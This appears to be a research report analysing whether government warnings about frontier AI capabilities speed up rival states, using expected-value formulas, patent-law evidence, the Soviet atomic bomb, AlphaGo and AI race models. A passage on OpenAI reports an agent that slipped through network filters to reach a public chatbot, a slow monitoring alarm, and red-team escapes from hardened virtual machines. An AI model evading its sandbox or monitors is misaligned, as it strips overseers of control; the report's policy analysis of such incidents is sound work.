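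The argument assumes that the warning contains no more than the announcement will, that the rival finds both equally believable, and that the rival's position doesn't get worse while it waits. The last assumption usually holds, because chips get cheaper and other developers publish useful tools. But if the leader's government cut off chip exports between the warning and the announcement, a rival that had been warned could stock up before the cutoff, and the warning could then save it more than w.

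Once the developer has announced the capability, w is zero and so is the limit, apart from any credibility that an official message adds. China reacted to Mythos Preview without a warning. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reported that by late June Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, was calling the model a "cyber nuclear weapon" and saying that China needed its own. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) said that China privately feared this one closed model. An American official who told Beijing that month that such a model existed would have given it no new information.

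In past cases, w could have ranged from about ten days, for the 3-SAT algorithm, to a year, for DeepMind's Gopher. A government would need part of that time to test a system and agree on the wording of a warning.

The same delay matters for agreements to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that could agree to pace their research, and assumes that each firm sees its rival's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive, because the cheat can build a larger lead before the other firm responds. Governments that warn each other early would shorten that lag. So when w is long, a warning may speed a rival up more but also does more to discourage cheating.

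### Earlier publication of American patents

A change in patent law offers a rough check on how close real speed-ups come to the limit. Until 2000, the US patent office published patents only when it granted them, on average about three and a half years after the application. It published most applications filed from 29 November 2000 after 18 months, about two years sooner. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) studies how other inventors used the extra time.

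The average time from a patent's application to its first citation by a later patent fell from 30–33 months before the change to 27–29 months after it. Disclosure two years earlier was therefore associated with follow-on work only three or four months earlier. Because the economy was also changing in those years, Hegde and colleagues compared 316,563 American patents with their European equivalents, which the European office had always published after 18 months. In this comparison, the waiting time fell more, by 25 to 29 percent, or roughly eight or nine months for the first citation. Both results are far below the limit of about 24 months.

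Citing a patent differs from matching an AI model, and a patent contains the method, which a warning would leave out. American inventors could also have read the European versions, so they may already have known some of what was published earlier in the United States. Still, the pattern suggests that w is an upper limit and that real speed-ups may be much smaller, because most people who could use the information do not act on it the day it appears.

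Earlier patent publication also mainly helped people who were ready to use the information. Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, found that publishing a year earlier raised citations by 12 percent, and that the share from closely related technologies rose slightly. Citations grew twice as much in patents filed by specialist patent-attorney firms, which are good at searching patent records, as in other patents. They conclude that earlier disclosure helps inventors within the limits of what they already pay attention to and can absorb. In AI, the rivals best able to use a warning are also the most likely to be working on the capability already.

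### An expected value

These considerations fit into a simple formula:

expected speed-up = (1 − p) × min(w, A)

Here p is the chance that the rival is already working on the capability, in which case the formula assumes that the warning saves it no time. A is the time a rival that is not working on it would save by learning that the capability is feasible, compared with never hearing the news. The formula uses the smaller of w and A because the warning can save no more time than A, and no more than w, the wait for the announcement.

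Take a capability that the developer will announce in three months and that the rival is probably already pursuing. With p = 0.8, w = 3 and A = 6, the expected speed-up is

(1 − 0.8) × 3 = 0.6 months

or about 18 days. Now take a capability that nobody will ever announce and that the rival is less likely to be pursuing. There is no w to limit the effect, so with p = 0.3 and A = 6 it is

(1 − 0.3) × 6 = 4.2 months

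All these inputs are illustrative. A is the hardest to estimate, so the table varies it from 1 to 18 months, Cottier's range for GPT-3.

| A | Announced in 3 months, p = 0.8 | Never announced, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.2 months | 0.7 months |
| 3 months | 0.6 months | 2.1 months |
| 6 months | 0.6 months | 4.2 months |
| 12 months | 0.6 months | 8.4 months |
| 18 months | 0.6 months | 12.6 months |

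If an announcement is close, a government hardly needs to know A, because any value above three months gives the same estimate of how much a warning would add. If no announcement is coming, the estimate depends almost entirely on A and ranges from three weeks to more than a year.

The 0.6 months is an average of an 80 percent chance that the warning saves the rival no time and a 20 percent chance that it saves three months. An official who could not accept the rival having the system three months sooner should not be reassured by the average.

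### Choosing A

Cottier's central estimate of six months for DeepMind and Google is only a rough proxy for A, and it could be too high or too low. It is probably too high for a bare warning, because it reflects everything OpenAI disclosed about GPT-3.

But a developer with nothing under way might have gained more than DeepMind did. Using Cottier's figure for A and then multiplying by (1 − p) may also count the same thing twice, since his estimate already allows for rivals that were partly on their way. If his six months averaged an even chance of no effect with an even chance of a real one, the real one would be

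6 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 12 months

Nobody can say how far the two errors cancel out.

### Choosing p

Research on simultaneous discovery seems to suggest that p is very small. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies of how often two groups arrive at the same idea and finds a rate of about 2 to 3 percent for typical scientific papers. The rate is 2.9 percent in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, which has unusually good records. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea stayed at 2 to 3 percent a year, an idea that its discoverer dropped would more likely than not still be unpublished 20 years later.

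*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) searched papers from a leading machine-learning conference and found simultaneous discoveries to be ten times rarer in AI than in physics. The study suggests this may be an undercount, because the search excluded pairs in which one paper cited the other. AI researchers post their papers online before publication, so a group that is a few weeks behind reads the first paper and cites it, which makes its own parallel discovery look like a follow-up.

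These rates also describe ordinary ideas, most of which nobody else was looking for. Rivals are more likely to be looking for a dangerous capability if developers and governments have already named it as a threshold to test for. Stein and Ryan Hill found that proteins with more scientific potential attracted more competing teams, and that those teams finished sooner (Stein 2021). Clancy concludes that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas that people know will be important. A rival is far more likely to be working on ways to find software flaws, which its own customers will pay for, than on a skill that nobody has thought to look for.

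Political separation can keep p low for a long time. After the First World War began, scientists cited papers from the enemy side 85 percent less, relative to their earlier share, and the two sides' topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. In 1990, as Soviet mathematics opened up to the West, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said he had recently asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. No American he asked had been able to help, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy is careful not to conclude that the two sides missed most of each other's discoveries. American and Chinese AI developers are much less isolated than these scientists were, since they read each other's papers and often use each other's models.

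A warning goes to a state, which may have several capable developers, so p should be the chance that at least one of them is at work. If four companies each had a one-in-three chance, independently of one another, it would be

1 − (2/3)⁴ = 0.80

The chances are correlated because the companies read the same news and compete for the same customers. If one has overlooked a capability, the others probably have too, which lowers p for the state.

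### Rivals that are already working

Under the formula, a warning does not speed up a rival that is already working on the capability, but such a rival may still hurry. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), Hill and Stein found that scientists in the most competitive races to solve protein structures submitted their results two months faster than those working on lower-priority proteins, but did significantly worse work. The two groups also differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with people cutting corners when they fear losing a race.

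*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found something similar in a game where players chose between slower, safe development and faster, unsafe development. Competitive pressure made the unsafe option attractive even to players who would bear the risk themselves, although they chose it less often when that risk was very high. A laboratory game differs greatly from a national AI programme, but a warning that tells a rival it is behind could push it to skip safety tests and reach the dangerous capability sooner.

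Adding a term for this gives

expected speed-up = p × B + (1 − p) × min(w, A)

where B is the time that a rival already at work saves by hurrying. If B were one month in the first example, the expected speed-up would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 months. So when p is high, a small amount of haste can matter more than knowledge of feasibility. B could also be negative, if the rival gives up because it no longer expects to win, as Choi's model allows. B cannot exceed w either, since the argument for the limit covers any way of reacting to the news.

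### Two readings of short lags

Every lag in the record runs from an announcement, so it shows how long rivals took to match a capability after they had heard about it. The record therefore can't support the argument that warnings are harmless because rivals match new capabilities within months anyway. That argument requires evidence of how quickly rivals match capabilities they haven't heard about.

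A rival that matches a capability four months after an announcement may have matched it by then anyway, or the news may have saved it a year. If announcements speed rivals up a great deal, we would expect short lags.

The two readings lead to different advice only in some cases. On one reading, a warning three months before an announcement adds at most three months, and a warning about a capability that would have stayed secret adds perhaps a year. On the other reading, neither warning adds anything. Short lags after public announcements are therefore least informative about capabilities that would have stayed secret, which is where a government would most need the answer.

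| Evidence | If the rival would have matched anyway | If the news sped the rival up | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before the announcement | Substantial and aimed at the same capability | Little, or aimed at something else | DeepMind was scaling up before GPT-3, and DeepSeek had its training algorithm before o1 |
| Simultaneous discovery | The rival has the result before it hears of the leader's | The rival gets the result only afterwards | Anthropic had its 3-SAT result before OpenAI's announcement |
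| Spending and staff after the announcement | The rival keeps to its plans | The rival moves people and chips to the project | GPT-3 gave DeepMind "an organizational push", and a rumour led OpenAI to set thousands of agents to work |

The most useful evidence is that a rival was already working on the capability itself before the announcement. If the rival matches the capability in less time than assembling the system alone would take, it must have started earlier, as with GPT-5.5 after Mythos Preview. Earlier work on a component is weaker evidence. DeepSeek had its algorithm before o1, but without o1 it might not have used the algorithm to train long chains of thought so soon.

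Simultaneous discoveries are good evidence but hard to find, because a company that comes second has little reason to publish the date of its result. Structural biologists partly solved this problem with the Protein Data Bank, where scientists deposit a structure confidentially before they publish it. Researchers can later use the deposits to identify teams that unknowingly worked on the same protein. AI developers have no such register, but if they deposited dated test results with a trusted body, outsiders could eventually work out how often developers reach a capability before hearing that a rival has it.

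Changes in spending can reveal an effect long before a rival has a finished model. Hegde and colleagues found that firms in fields where the patent law brought disclosure forward by about an extra 16 months raised their research spending by 4 percent. They could attribute the rise to disclosure because they compared more affected firms with less affected ones. A study of AI announcements could compare developers that already had a similar project with developers that did not, using their chip orders, job advertisements and internal use of compute before and after an announcement. A rise in spending alone would prove little, because AI budgets have been growing quickly even without surprising news.

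## When a warning could still speed rivals up

Every lag in the record is measured from a public announcement, so past lags could mislead a government about how quickly rivals would respond to a warning that differs from those announcements. The warning might reveal a capability that the developer means to keep secret, settle doubts that remain after a company's own claims, or give away part of the method. It would also go to ministers, who can redirect a whole country's chips and money.

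### Models that companies keep to themselves

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that by late 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were arguing about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies do that, a government warning could tell rivals about capabilities that no company announcement would have revealed.

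Some of this secret is already out, though. Rivals can learn from Mills' story alone that the hidden models have advanced quickly in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, partly through reinforcement learning. A sceptic could dismiss the anonymous employees' accounts, but would find it harder to dismiss the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove it, and anyone can have a computer check the proof.

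OpenAI published something very close to a capability warning on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber skills in the company's safety framework. OpenAI had reached that judgement on 7 August. If the US government had warned China that day, the warning would have come 11 days before the public disclosure and could have saved a Chinese developer at most 11 days. OpenAI also said it had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, which gives competitors a good idea of where it expects further gains.

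News of OpenAI's second pause spread just as fast. On 20 September, an agent meant to use an offline copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and published an account on 25 September. Four days later, the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported the details in Chinese in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), including the gap, the 15 minutes OpenAI's monitoring system took to raise an alarm, and the decision not to restart the affected run.

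OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported three weeks later. The company had meanwhile set its strongest models to attack its own defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the results included escapes from hardened virtual machines, which are meant to seal a program off from the computer it runs on. A rival government that read these posts would have a good idea of what skills American developers were struggling to contain.

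But we only know about the secrets that came out. OpenAI wrote about its models because one of them had escaped its limits, and Anthropic's mathematician wanted to publish a proof. A capability that causes no accident and proves no theorem may stay secret for a year, as DeepMind's Gopher did. The reports from the autumn also describe broad fields and give few test results. A government would therefore reveal little by confirming that American companies have much stronger models in private, but much more by saying that one of those models had crossed a threshold in biology, since none of these reports mentions that.

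### What a government's word adds

Companies gain from making their models sound powerful. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was getting closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and called for the option of a temporary global pause. Critics have called such warnings marketing hype (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). An intelligence agency has no model to sell, so a rival that doubts a company's warning might believe an agency's.

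A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a rival gives a capability a 20 percent chance of being real. It thinks that a company would claim the capability 90 percent of the time if it were real, and 50 percent of the time if it were not. After hearing the claim, the rival should believe it with probability

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 31 percent

If the rival thinks a government would make a false claim only 10 percent of the time, the same claim from a government raises its belief to

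(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69 percent

The numbers are invented, but a developer that would ignore a 31 percent chance might well start a project at 69.

But governments have their own reasons to mislead. In the economic literature that Song and Zhao review, some firms disclose progress to show strength or to make competitors give up, and a state could issue a warning for the same reasons. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried this with long-range missiles, declaring in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly instead of giving way. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles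 and the Soviet Union had 4. A rival that can't check an official warning may imagine something worse than the facts and respond to that.

Companies can also make themselves believable by acting against their own commercial interests. In August OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the next month the company held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not meet its safety standard. Few companies would delay a product just to impress people with how dangerous it is. A government's confirmation adds less after such a step than it would after a press release.

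Engineers in the rival state may not need convincing that self-improving AI is feasible. In March, about three months before Anthropic's statement, Luo Fuli, who leads development of the Chinese company Xiaomi's AI model, told a state-backed forum that she already saw an "implementable and actionable path" to AI that improves itself. Chow adds that the room was full of policymakers and investors. Luo would have learned nothing about feasibility from an American warning about self-improving AI, though it might have helped her get a larger budget from that audience.

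### A sparse and a detailed warning

Two invented warnings about the same imaginary model show how quickly extra facts turn into help with the method. The sparse one reads:

> An AI system developed in our country can now break into well-defended computer networks without human help. We expect others to have similar systems soon. We advise you to speed up repairs to the computer networks of hospitals, power grids and banks.

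The detailed one reads:

> An AI system developed in our country took over a copy of a hospital network in 9 of 10 attempts. Its developer trained an existing language model by reinforcement learning on 40,000 simulated break-ins, using about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain it. The system succeeded only when it was allowed at least 5 million tokens per attempt.

A developer that hears the sparse warning learns that the capability exists and what it does, but still has to find out whether it came from a larger model, better data, a new algorithm or a set of tools around an ordinary model. Each fact in the detailed warning removes part of that search.

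| Fact in the detailed warning | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 attempts on a hospital network | Build the same test and measure its own models against it |
| Reinforcement learning on an existing model | Skip the year or more that a new base model might take |
| 40,000 simulated break-ins | Hire enough people to build that many, and not give up after 2,000 |
| A fifth of the pretraining compute | Work out whether it already has the chips |
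| At least 5 million tokens per attempt | Give its current model more time and see whether it can already do this |

The last fact is probably the most dangerous because a rival could test it in an afternoon. If the rival's model already had the skill but nobody had let it run long enough to show it, the warning would give the rival the capability at once.

A warning could speed rivals up if it revealed a technical finding, such as DeepSeek's early finding that reinforcement learning worked much better on larger models. In the autumn of 2024, one sentence disclosing this could have saved other groups months of work. An official who didn't know what those groups were trying would have thought the sentence harmless.

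Officials could reduce the risk by limiting the warning to what the system can do. A hospital needs to know what kind of attack to expect and how soon, but it can patch its servers without knowing the size of the training run. The receiving government has a fair reason to ask about compute, though, because a capability that costs $1 million to develop will spread to criminals much sooner than one that costs $1 billion. Officials would do well to decide beforehand how they will answer.

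### Hiroshima and the Soviet bomb

The atomic bomb is the classic example of a secret that a country gave away by using it. On this view, the most important fact about the bomb was that it worked, and the United States revealed that by bombing Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb just over four years later, on 29 August 1949.

The Soviet case also includes a capability warning. On 24 July 1945, at the Potsdam conference, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had "a new weapon of unusual destructive force". He did not say it was an atomic bomb, so the remark gave even less detail than the first example above. Stalin showed little interest, but he knew more than Truman realised because Soviet spies had been reporting on the American project for years. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, worked at Los Alamos and had already passed on a description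 of the plutonium bomb.

A rival can also learn from secrecy if it knows what would normally be published. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from American and British journals, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. A small one began the following year under Igor Kurchatov.

Hiroshima made the bomb the Soviet state's top priority, which knowing that it was feasible had not done. Soviet scientists had believed in the bomb for years, and Kurchatov and the officials running the spies were already convinced. On 20 August, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin put the project under a special committee led by Lavrenty Beria, his head of security, with first call on labour and materials. Marshal Zhukov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin had already spoken at Potsdam of telling Kurchatov to hurry,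 so Truman's remark may have had some effect, but the large reorganisation came only after the bombing.

The American government then published part of the method. The Smyth Report, an official history by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, came out on 12 August 1945. It described the ways of separating uranium that had worked on an industrial scale, and how reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. It left out implosion, the technique of squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives until it detonates, but Fuchs had already supplied that. Much of the report confirmed what the few Soviet scientists who could read the spies' reports already knew. But a Soviet publisher printed some 30,000 copies in early 1946, so engineers without access to intelligence could also learn which approaches the Americans had built factories for.

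Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing the philosopher Toby Ord, estimate that spying saved the Soviet bomb project a year or two. Even drawings of a working bomb therefore saved perhaps a third of the time the project might otherwise have taken after the war. Nobody can separate out the effect of Hiroshima, because the Soviet Union also had the spies' information. The project spent much of its four postwar years finding uranium and building reactors and chemical plants. Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, later said that the uranium Soviet teams took from Germany in 1945 saved about a year.

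British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, so they knew the bomb was feasible and understood much of how to build it. The British government decided in January 1947 to build one and tested it in October 1952, almost six years later. Britain had more knowledge than most spies could steal, but it put far fewer people and much less money into the project than Stalin did.

The Soviet bomb project gives reasons both to doubt and to expect that a warning could speed up AI rivals. A warning alone did little in July 1945, while a demonstration led Stalin to put the state's full resources behind the project within two weeks. But Kurchatov had to wait for mines and factories, whereas AI developers can redirect chips they already own. A state that mobilised as Stalin's did would probably see results from an AI project much sooner than the four years the Soviet bomb took.

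Details about the bomb also mattered most when uncertainty was greatest. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. A country that believed the higher figure had no reason to start building one, and it would have learned more from the correct amount than from any general statement that a bomb was possible.

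### AlphaGo, DeepSeek-R1 and the response of governments

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that originated in China. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called the win China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government told The New York Times that the match had been a turning point for officials.

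Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. The State Council had already listed AI among its priorities in July 2015, eight months before the match, and several ministries issued a three-year plan for the AI industry in May 2016. Ministries seldom write such a plan in two months, so they had probably begun it before the match. American policy may also have mattered, since the White House published a strategy for AI research in October 2016. We can say with confidence only that AlphaGo added urgency to a priority that was already rising.

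DeepMind published AlphaGo's method in January 2016. By March 2017, Tencent's Go program, Fine Art, had won the leading computer tournament and was beating top professionals online. That was a year after AlphaGo's match and four months before the State Council's plan, so the plan cannot have contributed to this capability. It probably did more for later ones, because it encouraged local governments and universities to spend on AI in general. An estimate of the speed-up for one capability leaves out that kind of effect.

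Americans had their own shock in January 2025. DeepSeek-R1 came out on the 20th, and on the 27th the chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value. President Trump called the model a "wake-up call". Much of what looks like the American response was already under way by then. Trump had presented Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend $500 billion on data centres, on the 21st. He ordered an AI action plan on the 23rd, and Meta announced up to $65 billion of spending for the year on the 24th. All three came before Nvidia's fall, so none can have been a reaction to it, and the size of the projects suggests that planning began long before R1.

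People disagree about how R1 affected later policy. Some in Washington took it as proof that export controls on chips had failed, and others as proof that they should be tighter. In April the government began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, but by the summer it was willing to allow sales again. The action plan in July encouraged American open-weight models, and many observers attributed this to DeepSeek's success. If they are right, R1 had a clearer effect on the direction of American policy than on its pace.

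The US response to Sputnik shows what a government can do when a suitable project is waiting. Wernher von Braun's team at the US Army had proposed a satellite years before, but the government had preferred the Navy's Vanguard programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Eisenhower gave Vanguard new priority after Sputnik flew on 4 October 1957. Von Braun's team got permission in November, and Vanguard's first attempt exploded in December. Von Braun's team put the first American satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958, 119 days after Sputnik. The speed-up for that team may have been large, because it already had the rocket and needed only permission.

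All three events were public, and voters, investors or colleagues expected leaders to respond. A confidential warning to a few ministers creates none of that pressure. But those ministers could quietly give the most promising company more chips within weeks, without having to publish a plan or consult anyone. The government that sent the warning might not find out for months.

### What race models say about information and risk

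Formal models of technology races deal with a related danger, that a rival which learns where it stands will cut corners on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and precautions slow it down:

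score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. Its safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the disaster leaves everybody with nothing. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its own enmity, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader takes only as much care as it can afford without being overtaken:

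leader's safety = gap to the second team ÷ enmity

With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With a gap of 1 or more it takes every precaution. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. Applying the formulas in the paper to two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
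|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but real developers know a good deal about their own abilities, so the practical comparison is between the last two columns. Sharing information about capabilities makes disaster more likely between bitter enemies but can make it less likely between milder rivals.

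Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of this set-up but allow for luck, so that the weaker state sometimes wins:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead in performance))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 88 percent of the time if m is 10. In the plotted example, which has high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above it. When m is low, luck matters a lot, so cutting corners gains a state little, and a laggard that learns how far behind it is tends to stop trying. When m is high, small leads decide the race, and two states that discover they are close will both drop their precautions.

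They expect races to be more decisive when a technology builds on an existing one and progress is predictable. Much of AI fits that description, since developers can forecast how a model will improve with more compute. A warning could also make a race seem more decisive by removing doubt about whether the goal can be reached.

The historical evidence for the model is thin. Its authors chose four cases to illustrate four combinations of gap and secrecy, and some fit their combinations loosely. For example, they credit South Africa's secrecy about its nuclear weapons with avoiding a race, but the country's neighbours could hardly have joined one.

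Both models also hold capability fixed. In them, news can make a team more careless, but the team can't become more capable by learning from it or buying more chips. The models therefore help estimate how much a rival hurries, but not how it responds to learning that a capability is feasible. With a warning, the receiver learns about the sender but the sender learns nothing new, and neither model covers this one-sided case. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and it does include doubt about whether the technology is possible. In that model, doubt makes the result of a race less certain for both sides, and a believable warning would remove some of that doubt.

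Other models suggest that a warning matters less than what comes with it. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high risk of disaster would stop if their rivals stopped, but when they can't observe each other well, each waits for the others to quit first. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A warning could open talks on a joint stop or on a bargain of this kind. If the warning is sent alone, the laggard learns that it is losing but gets no reason to slow down.

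Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could bring competitors so close together that the winner could not adopt any safety measure that caused a delay without losing its lead. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was more likely to be good for everyone. By that standard, the most useful part of OpenAI's September account to send a foreign government was the description of the hole in the network filters. Another developer could use that description to check its own filters the same day, without getting any closer to building the agent that got through.
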